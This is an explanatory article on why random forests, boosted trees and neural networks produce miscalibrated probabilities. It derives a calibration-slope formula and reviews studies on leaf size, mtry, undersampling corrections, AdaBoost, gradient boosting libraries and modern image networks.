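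Training cases are an extreme example of too few neighbours, because each is its own neighbour. If the trees are fully grown, the 63% of them trained on a given case return its label. Suppose its true probability is 0.3 and the other 37% of trees give it 0.3 on average. A positive training case then scores about 0.74 and a negative one about 0.11, so the forest separates its training data almost perfectly even though these cases can't be told apart. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* shows the same effect in maps of predicted risk for ovarian tumour patients. Predicted risk peaks wherever a training patient had the disease. Where many such patients lie close together, the peaks merge into a plateau that reflects real risk. An isolated patient leaves a local spike, and test patients with the disease tend to be elsewhere.

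These spikes make a forest overconfident on new cases. Some cases score high only because they happen to lie near a few positive training cases, and their true probability is lower. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that forests with default settings gave overly extreme scores when two classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. With more features, the trees became more diverse and the problem shrank.

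### One formula for both errors

Both errors can go into one equation. Let Q be the true probability of a case, m its average over all cases and V its variance. Suppose the forest's score is

S = m + s(Q − m) + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance v and is unrelated to Q. The factor s is the fraction of a true difference that survives in the scores. It is 1 if all the weight falls on truly similar cases, and it drops as dissimilar ones get more weight. The example of trees that err 10% of the time has s = 0.8, because true probabilities of 0 and 1 become 0.10 and 0.90.

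The slope of the best straight line through the reliability diagram is the covariance of S and Q divided by the variance of S. The noise is unrelated to Q, so the covariance is sV. The variance of S is s²V + v. Therefore

slope = sV / (s²V + v).

As with the log-odds slope, a value of this slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, but this slope is on the probability scale, so the two numbers will usually differ. The line describes the true curve exactly if Q and the noise are normally distributed, and approximately otherwise.

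In Olson and Wyner's simulation the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so V = 0.2² = 0.04. Consider two invented forests for that problem:

- A forest with s = 0.25 and v = 0.001 has a slope of 0.01 / (0.0025 + 0.001) = 2.9. Its scores centre on 0.45 and 0.55, and it is strongly underconfident. By the variance formula, this much noise corresponds to about 200 effective neighbours.
- A forest with s = 1 and v = 0.02 has a slope of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02) = 0.67. Its scores centre on the right values but scatter widely around them, and it is overconfident. This corresponds to about ten effective neighbours.

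The slope is 1 when v = s(1 − s)V, for example when s = 0.5, V = 0.04 and v = 0.01. In that case the forest's scores halve every true difference and add substantial noise, yet the reliability diagram follows the diagonal. Two errors can therefore offset each other and produce a good diagram, but they still raise the Brier score through grouping loss. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, a forest whose noise variance exceeds V/4 is overconfident for any s.

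The formula also shows why the same forest settings can lead to opposite results on different data. Keep s = 0.8 and v = 0.01 and change only the problem:

| True probabilities | V | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.14 |

When true probabilities differ little, most of the spread in the scores is noise and the forest is overconfident. As the classes become easier to separate, noise accounts for less of the spread and the calibration slope approaches 1/s, which is above 1. In the simulations in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, the slopes on test data were also higher when the classes were easier to separate.

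### What the settings change

Most of the settings that a user can change affect both s and v:

| Change | Effect on s | Effect on v |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper trees, smaller leaves | Rises towards 1 | Rises |
| Larger mtry | Rises if there are noise features | Usually rises, because the trees become more alike |
| More noise features | Falls | Depends on the other settings |
| More trees | None | Falls to a floor |

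Depth and leaf size determine how far from a query point a forest draws the training examples it averages. Shaker and Hüllermeier trained forests with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 8 on two overlapping classes, and a depth of 4 gave the best calibration. They conclude that depth has the largest effect of the settings they tuned. A larger minimum leaf size lowers both s and v, so it tends to raise the slope. This makes it a sensible first change for an overconfident forest but the wrong one for an underconfident forest.

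A larger mtry makes the scores more extreme. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, trained forests on simulated data with ten features. The scores ranged from 0.030 to 0.952 when each split considered two features and from 0.012 to 0.984 when it considered all ten. Phelps and colleagues explain that trees which choose from more features are more likely to split on the same one, so they agree more often. More extreme scores are an improvement if they come from a higher s and a fault if they come from a higher v, so the range alone doesn't show whether a larger mtry helped. Olson and Wyner point out that better splits also reach purity sooner, so the trees have fewer and larger leaves, which works against the extra noise.

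Noise features lower s because they take up places among the mtry candidates. In Olson and Wyner's simplified forest, the mtry needed to keep splits on the useful features grows with the number of noise features. The usual default, the square root of the number of features, can therefore be much too small for data with many noise features. With 50 features, the default is about 7, so a single useful feature would be a candidate at only 14% of splits.

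Adding trees leaves s alone, because the expected score of a forest is the expected score of one tree. It reduces v, but only in part. If each tree's score has variance σ² and any two trees' scores have correlation ρ, the average of T trees has variance

v = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / T.

The last term approaches zero as T grows. The blog post *Can Random Forests overfit?* (2022) shows that ρσ² remains even with an unlimited number of trees. All the trees learn from the same training set, so they fit some of the same noise.

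For fully grown trees at a true probability of 0.3, σ² is 0.21. With a correlation of 0.1, v is 0.040 for 10 trees, 0.023 for 100, 0.0214 for 500 and 0.021 in the limit. If s = 1 and V = 0.04, the slope rises from 0.50 with 10 trees to 0.64 with 100, and approaches 0.66 as more trees are added. Shaker and Hüllermeier saw this kind of improvement when they went from 5 to 50 to 500 trees and the points of the reliability diagram moved closer to the diagonal. In the example, removing the remaining overconfidence would require larger leaves, less similar trees, more training data or a correction fitted to the forest's scores.

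## What studies have measured about random forest calibration

Studies have found both overconfidence and underconfidence in random forests. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found forests underconfident on five of eight problems. Shaker and Hüllermeier found default forests overconfident when the classes overlap heavily, yet ranked forests among the best-calibrated methods on 30 real datasets. In the simulations of *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, calibration slopes on new cases ranged from 0.45 (badly overconfident) to 2.34 (badly underconfident).

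The slope, sV / (s²V + v), should be high when the classes are easy to separate (large V) and low when the scores are noisy (large v). Noise depends mostly on leaf size and the amount of training data, so those settings matter as much as the studies' conclusions when comparing results.

### The 2005 comparison

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. They trained each model on 4,000 cases, used another 1,000 to fit corrections, and tested on 4,366 to 35,222 cases, depending on the problem. They tried many settings for each method and, for the diagrams, kept the model with the best calibration before or after correction, so the forest curves show tuned forests rather than default ones.

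| Problem | Positives | Forest before correction |
|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 25% | Well calibrated |
| MG (medical) | 17% | Well calibrated |
| SLAC (particle physics) | 50% | Well calibrated |
| COV_TYPE | 36% | Slightly underconfident |
| MEDIS (medical) | 11% | Slightly underconfident |
| HS | 24% | Slightly underconfident |
| LETTER.p1 (the letter O against the rest) | 3% | Clearly underconfident |
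| LETTER.p2 (A–M against N–Z) | 53% | Clearly underconfident |

The rate of positives doesn't explain this pattern, since the two worst cases have rates of 3% and 53%. Class separation explains it better. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana judged from the scores of their well-calibrated neural networks that the LETTER and HS problems have few uncertain cases, while most SLAC cases are uncertain. Forests were underconfident on LETTER and HS and well calibrated on SLAC, as the formula predicts. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana give no such judgement for the other four problems, so this check covers only half of the table.

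Correcting the probabilities of bagged trees trained on the same data helped only slightly, and only on MEDIS and LETTER.p2. This supports the view that restricting the features at each split causes much of a forest's tendency to predict probabilities too far from 0 and 1, though both methods were poorly calibrated on LETTER.p2.

This paper can be cited as evidence that random forests are well calibrated or that they are not. It ranks random forests, bagged trees and neural networks as the best methods before correction, but its diagrams show distorted forest scores on most problems. The ranking uses squared error and log loss averaged over the eight problems, and both losses reward discrimination as well as calibration. A forest that separates the classes well can therefore rank near the top even when its scores are visibly too far from 0 and 1.

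### A demonstration with 100 training cases

In *Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers*, an example for scikit-learn, Metzen trained a random forest with default settings and three other classifiers on 100 of 100,000 artificial cases and tested them on the rest. Of the 20 features, two carry information, two are combinations of those two, and 16 are random numbers. The forest's scores peaked near 0.2 and 0.9 and rarely came close to 0 or 1.

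The forest's calibration curve was reasonably good, although a reader who saw only that histogram would conclude that the forest was underconfident. Metzen judged the forest not significantly more underconfident than the logistic regression, whose curve was the closest of the four to the diagonal.

The tiny training set is a large part of the story. A bootstrap sample of 100 cases contains about 63 distinct ones. Each split considers four features, and 38% of the time all four are noise:

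(16 × 15 × 14 × 13) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) = 0.38.

Even when a useful feature is available, a random one can look better by chance in a node with a dozen cases. The trees therefore make many mistakes, which pull the average score away from 0 and 1 and so lower s. The small sample also makes the scores noisy, which raises v. These changes push the slope in opposite directions and can leave the curve near the diagonal. Both s and v would be different with 10,000 training cases, so the example is a poor guide to forests on datasets of ordinary size.

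The huge test set can also mislead, because it gives a precise curve for only one forest, grown from one draw of 100 cases. With 10,000 cases in a bin, the standard error of the frequency is at most 0.005. Metzen calls the split unusual, suggests rerunning the example with other random seeds, and warns that for some seeds all four models are poorly calibrated.

### Three medical datasets and 48 simulated populations

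*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* began with a forest that sorted ovarian tumours into five types. The forest separated its training patients almost perfectly, which normally signals severe overfitting, but it still performed competitively with other models on new patients. The study then compared forests with multinomial logistic regression on three medical datasets. It measured discrimination with the polytomous discrimination index (PDI), which is the probability that a model, given one random patient from each outcome category, correctly identifies the patient who belongs to a given category. Random guessing gives a PDI of 1/5 with five categories and 1/3 with three.

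| Dataset | Patients | Categories | Forest, training | Forest, test | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 8,398 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Brain injury | 12,548 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Stroke | 15,141 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

These forests had 500 trees and a minimum leaf size of 2. On new patients, calibration was far better than on the training set for ovarian tumours, decent for the two most common outcomes after brain injury, and poor for stroke. Tuning the leaf size by log loss gave 8 for the ovarian data, 261 for brain injury and 591 for stroke. The forest with a minimum leaf size of 2 beat regression on the ovarian data, where the tuned size was close to 2, but lost on the other two datasets, where the tuned size was more than 100 times larger.

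The simulation part varied the populations systematically. Outcomes came from a logistic model with 20% positives, and five things changed:

- the features were all continuous or all binary;
- there were 4 useful features, 16 useful ones, or 4 useful ones plus 12 of pure noise;
- the correlation between features was 0 or 0.4;
- the best achievable AUROC was 0.75 or 0.90;
- the useful features had equal or unequal strength.

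That makes 48 populations. Forests were trained on 200 or 4,000 cases from each population, with a minimum leaf size of 2 or 20, giving 192 scenarios. Each scenario was run 1,000 times with new training data and a test set of 100,000 cases. The forests had 500 trees, and mtry was the square root of the number of features.

The median training AUROC was between 0.97 and 1 in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The exceptions had four binary features, or 16 binary features with the larger leaves. Four binary features have only 16 possible combinations of values, so a tree can't isolate individual cases however deep it grows. On new cases, the forests' AUROC was lower than the true model's by a median of 0.025 and by 0.13 at worst. The gap was 0.036 in the 114 scenarios where the training AUROC was at least 0.99, and 0.013 in the rest. The local probability peaks around training cases therefore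 worsened the ranking somewhat, but much less than one might expect from a perfect training AUROC.

Calibration slopes varied much more. The median slope was 0.92 in the scenarios with a near-perfect training AUROC and 1.10 in the others, but slopes in individual scenarios ranged from 0.45 to 2.34. Slopes rose mainly with better class separation and larger leaves, and also tended to be higher with more training data, binary features and uncorrelated features. The first three effects follow directly from the formula, since separation raises V while larger leaves and more data lower v. Binary features probably work in the same way, because they give trees fewer chances to create a leaf with an extreme class proportion by chance.

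More data did not bring the slope to 1. Forests that were already underconfident with 200 training cases were even more so with 4,000. This also follows from the formula. With s = 0.8, V = 0.04 and v = 0.01, the slope is 0.90, and the forest looks slightly overconfident. If more data cut v to 0.002, the slope rises to 1.16, and it approaches 1/s = 1.25 as v approaches 0. By contrast, the slope of a logistic regression with the right features approaches 1 on new data as the sample grows. A forest with a slope of 1 at one sample size may become underconfident with more data.

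On training cases, the median calibration slope was above 1 in every scenario, ranging from 1.10 to 19.4. For each training case, the 37% of trees built without it pull its score away from its outcome, so the scores are too moderate given their near-perfect separation of the classes. Across scenarios, the training slope was almost unrelated to the slope on new cases, with a rank correlation of −0.11. A calibration check on a forest's own training cases will show underconfidence even if the forest is badly overconfident on new cases.

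The study also found a median squared error of 0.008 between the scores and the true probabilities. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 where the average risk is 0.20, which is large for anyone who wants to use individual risks. A calibration slope near 1 would not reveal this error. With 200 training cases, smaller leaves went with lower variance and higher bias, the opposite of what the variance formula implies.

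The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* says that fully grown trees seldom hurt performance much. The simulations contradict this when the goal is to estimate a probability. They cover only logistic populations, two leaf sizes and one rule for mtry, so they don't show which leaf size is best. The tuned values of 8, 261 and 591 suggest that no fixed leaf size will always work.

### Overlapping classes

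Shaker and Hüllermeier varied how far apart the classes were. They drew 1,000 cases from two bell-shaped distributions, one per class, that started in the same place, then moved one away in 20 steps until the two no longer overlapped. They repeated this with 2, 5, 10 and 20 features. They tested three uncorrected forests: a default one with 100 trees, one with 500 trees, and one with depth, leaf size and other settings tuned by random search with cross-validation.

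With heavy overlap and few features, every correction method beat both the default forest and the larger one, and tuning worked as well as correction. In the extreme case, where the clouds coincide, every true probability is 0.5, so V = 0, all variation in the scores is noise, and the best tree makes no splits. Averaging more trees doesn't remove the noise they share, which is why 500 trees didn't solve the problem.

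Shaker and Hüllermeier say that heavy overlap is rare in practice. That seems optimistic for medicine, where outcomes are often hard to predict. The two cardiovascular models described earlier, for instance, had AUROCs below 0.78.

One of their plots shows the score of a default forest against the true probability for two overlapping clouds. The points scatter widely around the diagonal without any visible bias, unlike those of a support vector machine. This doesn't establish that the forest is calibrated, because the plot groups cases by true probability, whereas calibration groups them by score. If the scores are noisy but right on average at each true probability (s = 1), the slope of an ordinary reliability diagram is V / (V + v), which is below 1, so the forest would look overconfident there.

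### Thirty real datasets, and whether correction helps

The 30 real datasets in Shaker and Hüllermeier range from 130 to 14,980 cases and from 4 to 299 features. Two of them have the same size and identical results for every method, so they are almost certainly one breast cancer dataset under two names. Shaker and Hüllermeier used 10-fold cross-validation, repeated five times. They held out one fold for testing and, for methods that needed a calibration set, a second fold, which left eight folds instead of nine for growing the forest.

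The table gives averages over the datasets for the uncorrected forests and for five corrections. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, beta calibration fits a more flexible curve, and Venn-Abers prediction is a variant of isotonic regression. Parameterized probability adjustment (PPA), which Henrik Boström designed for forests in 2008, moves each score a fraction r of the way towards the predicted class, so with r = 0.2 a score of 0.7 becomes 0.76 and a score of 0.2 becomes 0.16.

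| Forest | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 100 trees | 0.086 | 0.340 | 0.081 |
| 500 trees | 0.085 | 0.303 | 0.081 |
| Tuned | 0.088 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| PPA | 0.089 | 0.309 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 0.090 | 0.292 | 0.094 |
| Beta calibration | 0.093 | 0.424 | 0.092 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.064 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.096 | 1.022 | 0.080 |

No correction method consistently beat the uncorrected forests. On the Brier score, the three uncorrected forests were statistically tied for best with PPA and curtailment, which ignores small leaves. Shaker and Hüllermeier conclude that a well-tuned forest performs at least as well as the best correction methods.

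Tuning failed badly on *eeg*, the largest dataset, where the tuned forest had a Brier score of 0.200 and the default forest 0.068. Without that dataset, the order of the averages reverses, with 0.084 for the tuned forest, 0.085 for 500 trees and 0.086 for the default. A random search can evidently land on bad settings, so a tuned forest should be compared with the default one before anyone relies on it.

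On *eeg*, the default forest classified 93% of cases correctly, the tuned forest 72%, and the forests with Platt scaling or isotonic regression 73%. Neither correction can reverse the order in which a forest ranks the cases, so a drop of 20 points must come from the forest being corrected. The corrections were apparently applied to tuned forests. If so, the results show that correcting an already tuned forest adds little, which is a weaker claim than saying that tuning can replace correction on an untuned one.

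The small datasets also put the corrections at a disadvantage. The median dataset has about 670 cases, so a typical calibration set had fewer than 70. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases and found that correction helped forests once the set was large enough. After correction with 1,000 cases, forests were among the three best methods in their comparison, along with boosted trees and support vector machines. The two studies are consistent if correction helps forests only when labelled cases are plentiful. But on Shaker and Hüllermeier's simulated data with several clusters per class, no corrected forest came as close to the true probabilities as the tuned one, although the calibration set was as large as the training set. Park and Ho, in *CaliForest*, avoid giving up training data by fitting the correction to out-of-bag cases, the ones that a tree's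 bootstrap sample left out.

The ECE column is the least trustworthy. Shaker and Hüllermeier used 20 equal-width bins, and one of their datasets, of sonar recordings, has only 208 cases. Even with all 208 pooled, a perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread scores would have an expected ECE of about 0.096, and the default forest's was 0.089. Venn-Abers had the lowest ECE but nearly the highest Brier score. Shaker and Hüllermeier explain that ECE is less noisy for methods that put most cases into a few bins, and in their calibration-set experiment Venn-Abers and isotonic regression were among the methods that concentrated the scores most.

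On the Brier score, the forest of 500 trees had the best average rank of 11 models (3.10), just ahead of tuned boosted trees (3.33). On log loss, tuned boosted trees had the best average rank (2.57), followed by the tuned forest (3.67). These rankings are the evidence for calling forests well calibrated, but like the 2005 ranking, they reflect both calibration and discrimination.

### Corrections inside the trees

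Studies of the Laplace correction conflict much less than they appear to. Shaker and Hüllermeier found that it improved log loss and ECE, and they present these gains as contrary to earlier studies. But in their tests on the 30 datasets, the correction also worsened the Brier score of the default and tuned forests, which agrees with Boström's 2007 report that it harmed accuracy, AUROC and the Brier score.

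The results differ because the two losses penalize errors differently. The correction rules out scores of exactly 0, which give an infinite log loss when the case turns out positive. But it also pulls the other scores towards 0.5, which worsens the Brier score by more than removing the zeros improves it. The correction is therefore useful for avoiding rare, severe errors, but not for minimizing average squared error.

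Two 2021 studies reviewed by Shaker and Hüllermeier found that calibrating each tree before averaging gives worse final scores than calibrating the average, and sometimes worse scores than no calibration. Averaging calibrated scores that disagree gives a score too close to the middle. A forest therefore needs trees whose individual scores are a little too extreme, and any correction should come after averaging.

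### Why undersampling shifts the scores

When positives are rare, many practitioners undersample: they keep all the positive training cases and only a random fraction β of the negative ones. This makes training faster and the classes more balanced. It also changes the probabilities that the model learns. If a case has true probability q, its odds in the thinned data are

[q / (1 − q)] / β,

because the negatives like it have become rarer by the factor β. With β = 0.03, a true probability of 2% becomes 40%. On the log-odds scale every case moves up by the same amount, log(1/β), so an ideal model would keep its ranking but overestimate every risk.

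The standard remedy solves this equation for the original probability. If pₛ is the score of the model trained on the thinned data, the corrected score is

p = βpₛ / (βpₛ + 1 − pₛ).

The formula has no parameters to fit and needs no calibration set, but it assumes that pₛ is a correct probability for the thinned data. Suppose an underconfident forest gives 0.90 to a group of cases whose frequency of positives in the thinned data is 0.98. With β = 0.03, the formula turns 0.90 into 0.21, but the right answer is 0.60, so an error of 0.08 grows to almost 0.40.

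Phelps and colleagues tested the formula on wildfires in the Lac La Biche region of Alberta. Each case was a 10 km by 10 km square on one day, and people had started a fire in 0.06% of the training cases. The researchers trained forests on data from 1996 to 2011 and used them to predict fires from 2012 to 2016. They varied β from 0.01 to 0.10 and mtry from 1 to 15, applied the formula, and summed the scores to get the expected number of fires. The totals rose with both β and mtry, and the largest was more than 40% above the smallest, although neither setting should affect the total.

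The same trends appeared in 100 simulated datasets with about 2% positives, where almost every forest overestimated that rate. The highest average estimate was nearly 20% above the lowest.

mtry affects the corrected scores because a larger mtry makes a forest's scores more extreme, and the correction formula is very steep near 1. In the ten-feature simulation described earlier, where β was 0.03, the average scores with mtry = 2 and mtry = 10 were practically equal before correction. The formula turned the two highest scores, 0.952 and 0.984, into 0.373 and 0.649, and the average corrected score was 4.9% higher with mtry = 10. Similarly, two cases scored 0.5 both become 0.029, but if a different forest scores them 0.3 and 0.7, they become 0.013 and 0.065. Their average is then 0.039, although the average before correction was the same.

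The effect of β has another cause. Phelps and colleagues grew single trees to purity on a million simulated cases and divided the average score on new cases by the average true probability. The ratio should be 1:

| Positives in the data | Average score ÷ average true probability |
|---|---|
| 49.8% | 1.00 |
| 30.5% | 1.04 |
| 16.0% | 1.11 |
| 6.1% | 1.19 |
| 2.1% | 1.23 |
| 0.2% | 1.16 |

The trees overestimated the probability of the rare class, and by more when the class was rarer. A larger β leaves the training data less balanced. In the simulated datasets, β = 0.025 gives about 46% positives and β = 0.10 gives about 18%, so the trees overestimate more at β = 0.10, and the error carries through the formula.

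This overprediction contradicts the common belief that decision trees neglect the rare class, but the effect isn't universal. With normally distributed features, the excess never went above 4%. On the wildfire data, using 11 features instead of 15 reversed the trend with β in the Python software, and an R implementation gave clearly different totals. With β = 0.001, some forests predicted more than twice as many fires as occurred. Phelps and colleagues have no explanation for these results. The trend with mtry appeared in every configuration.

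Balanced random forests undersample the data separately for each tree, drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives with replacement. Phelps and colleagues argue that the formula fails here even in theory, because each tree contains only about 63% of the distinct positives, while the formula assumes that it contains all of them. Repeated positives count more than once, however, which offsets at least part of the shortfall. Phelps and colleagues leave the effect of these repeats for later work.

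They advise replacing the formula with a correction learned from data, such as beta calibration, which can remove both the forest's own distortion and the shift from undersampling. They expect this to work better but did not test it. The cases used to fit the correction must keep the natural share of positives, because a curve fitted to undersampled data would reproduce the inflated risks.

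## Why boosted trees and neural networks become miscalibrated

A random forest grows its trees independently and averages them. Boosting grows them one after another, and each new tree concentrates on the cases the earlier ones got wrong. The distortion in the boosted scores therefore comes from the loss the trees jointly minimise and from the length of training, which also distorts the scores of neural networks.

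### AdaBoost

AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm, codes the classes as +1 and −1 and works as follows:

1. Give every training case the same weight.
2. Fit a tree to the weighted cases and compute e, the share of the total weight that it misclassifies.
3. Give the tree a vote of α = ½ log((1 − e)/e).
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified case by exp(α) and of every other case by exp(−α), then return to step 2.

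A tree with weighted error e = 0.3 gets a vote of 0.42, and the cases it misclassified then count 2.3 times as much as before, relative to the others. Under the new weights, the same tree would have a weighted error of exactly 0.5, so the next tree has to fit a different pattern.

The sum of the votes, F = Σ αh, where h is each tree's answer of +1 or −1, minimises the average of exp(−yF) over the training cases. For a case whose true probability is q, the expected value of this exponential loss is

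q exp(−F) + (1 − q) exp(F),

which is lowest at

F = ½ log(q / (1 − q)).

The sum of votes, F, therefore estimates half the log-odds, so the estimated probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−2F)). Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, call this conversion logistic correction and credit the underlying analysis to Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani.

Many users take a different number as the score, namely the weighted share of trees that vote positive. If A is the total of all the votes α, this normalised score f satisfies F = A(2f − 1), so

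q = 1 / (1 + exp(−2A(2f − 1))).

That is an S-shaped curve in f with slope A in the middle. With A = 5, a normalised score of 0.6 corresponds to a true probability of 0.88, and 0.7 corresponds to 0.98. The score is badly underconfident even though F is exactly right.

More rounds make this worse. For a case with q = 0.9, F should stay near 1.10, but A grows with every tree, so the normalised score falls from 0.61 when A = 5 to 0.53 when A = 20. A case can score close to 1 only if nearly every tree votes for it, including the late ones, whose training concentrates on difficult cases and gives easy ones little weight. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana plotted histograms of the scores on one problem after 1, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 1,024 rounds. The scores move away from 0 and 1 until they collect on either side of the decision boundary.

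Logistic correction would solve the problem if F stayed near half the log-odds. It does so with stumps, which are trees with a single split. Full trees can separate the training classes perfectly, and then F can grow without limit and the corrected scores become 0s and 1s. The table gives the average log loss on the same eight problems as the 2005 comparison (apparently in base-2 logarithms):

| Source of the probability | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
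|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Logistic correction | 0.469 | 0.560 |
| Boosting on log loss directly | 0.491 | 0.499 |
| Sigmoid fitted to held-out cases | 0.464 | 0.380 |

The full trees hold the most information (last row), but every method that uses only the training data loses much of it. For full trees, boosting on log loss was slightly worse than the crude normalised score.

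### Gradient boosting on log loss

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, the three most widely used boosting libraries today, normally minimise log loss for two-class problems. The sum of the trees' outputs, F, is then the full log-odds, and the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−F)). The scores are no longer pushed towards 0.5 by dividing by the total vote, and whether they are overconfident or underconfident depends on when training stops.

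In XGBoost, a leaf adds to F the amount

η × Σ(y − p) / (Σ p(1 − p) + λ),

where the sums run over the training cases in the leaf, p is their current score, η is the learning rate and λ is a penalty that shrinks small leaves. Suppose four positive cases share a leaf, all with a current score of 0.3, and take η = 0.1 and λ = 1. The leaf adds 0.1 × 2.8 / 1.84 = 0.15 to their log-odds, which raises the score to 0.33. If the four keep landing in a leaf together, they score about 0.58 after 10 rounds and 0.96 after 100.

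Suppose new cases like these are positive 70% of the time, and the four training cases were all positive by luck. After 10 rounds the model is underconfident about such cases, and after 100 it is overconfident. The training loss doesn't show when the score passes 70%, because the loss on four positive cases keeps falling as their score approaches 1. Shallow trees, larger leaves, a stronger penalty and early stopping all limit how far the score rises.

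*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) tests the three libraries without any correction on the 30 two-class problems that Manokhin and Grønhaug used, with five test folds each. It measures calibration by the absolute value of Spiegelhalter's Z, which exceeds 1.96 in only 5% of folds if a model is calibrated.

| Library | Mean absolute Z | Median | Folds above 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1.88 | 1.57 | 40% |
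| LightGBM | 5.61 | 5.15 | 81% |
| XGBoost | 8.70 | 9.57 | 97% |

Even the best of the three fails the test eight times as often as a calibrated model would. CatBoost and XGBoost minimise the same loss, so the very large gap between them suggests that their tree-building rules and settings are responsible. scikit-learn's two gradient-boosting classifiers also differ. Among 21 models, the older one had an average rank of 7.4 on this measure and the histogram-based one had 12.0.

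Z grows with the size of the test set, and the datasets range from about 500 to 50,000 rows, so its values aren't directly comparable across datasets. The comparison between libraries is still valid because all three used the same folds. The table reports absolute values, so it doesn't show whether XGBoost's scores were too extreme, although the mechanism above makes that the more likely fault after many rounds.

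Correcting the distortion with Venn-Abers prediction cut XGBoost's mean absolute Z from 8.70 to 1.26 and its log loss by 11% to 13% (Manokhin gives slightly different figures in two places). The same correction raised CatBoost's log loss by 2%. Part of that increase may come from the smaller training set, because the calibration cases are held out of it, as Manokhin and Grønhaug point out.

### Softmax, and why the loss keeps falling

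The last layer of a neural network classifier outputs one number per class, z₁ to z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into scores that are positive and add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

With two classes, the difference between the two logits is the log-odds, so the name agrees with the earlier one.

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the scores but not their order, so the predicted class stays the same. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

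Suppose a network has reached the point where it classifies every training case correctly, with logits of 2 for the right class, 1 for the runner-up and 0 for the third. On new cases it produces logits of the same size but is right only 70% of the time, and when it is wrong the runner-up is the true class. The table shows what happens if training does nothing further except enlarge the logits:

| Logits multiplied by | Top score | Training log loss | Test log loss | Test accuracy |
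|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 70% |

The training loss falls in every row, so an optimiser that uses only the training cases keeps updating the network. At the start, the top score is close to the accuracy, but by the third row the top score is 95% and the accuracy is 70%. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, and with unlimited data it would prevent this. But once the network has memorised the training cases, it can still lower the loss on them by raising its confidence.

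### The 2017 result

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this happens in practice. They computed ECE on the score of the top class, using 15 equal-width bins. The two collections of small photographs below, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred, each had 10,000 test images.

| Network | Layers | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
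|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (1998 design) | 5 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| ResNet | 110 | 4.6% | 16.5% |

Binning noise is too small to account for these numbers. The newer networks were more accurate than LeNet but worse calibrated. A network that gives almost every case a score near 1 has an ECE about equal to its error rate, which is one reason the gaps are so much wider on the harder dataset. On photographs of house numbers, where the network's error rate was only 2%, ECE was 0.4%.

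Guo and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. ECE rose substantially when they added layers to a ResNet with a fixed number of filters, or filters to one with a fixed depth. It also rose when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, to a six-layer network, even though accuracy improved slightly. Reducing weight decay, the penalty on large weights, raised ECE too. Weight decay is the easiest of these to connect with the mechanism, because smaller weights produce smaller logits. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty well past the value that gave the best accuracy. They don't claim that these changes cause miscalibration, and they say it is hard to tell how batch normalisation affects the scores.

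The test error and test log loss of a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 both dropped when the learning rate fell at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The log loss then rose again, while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network was overfitting, which made its probabilities worse but not its predicted classes.

The paper presents this as a reversal of the 2005 comparison, in which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found neural networks well calibrated. The contrast is real but probably overstated, because the 2005 networks were small, the problems had only two classes, and the diagrams showed only the best-calibrated settings. Small networks are not guaranteed to be well calibrated either. In Manokhin's ranking of 21 models on tabular data, a plain multilayer perceptron came fifth from the bottom on absolute Z, just ahead of XGBoost.

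### Newer image models

Bigger and more accurate networks are not always worse calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) evaluated 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), were among the most accurate models and also among the best calibrated.

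Within a family, larger models usually had higher calibration error after a one-parameter correction for general over- or underconfidence, but they also made fewer mistakes. Size did not fully explain the differences between families, since at any given accuracy the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large ResNets.

The amount of pretraining data explained little either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and the corrected ECE of a small model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and somewhat worse calibrated, which fits the mechanism above. Architecture is the main remaining candidate, but Minderer and colleagues call this speculation, and they did not isolate which part of the design is responsible.

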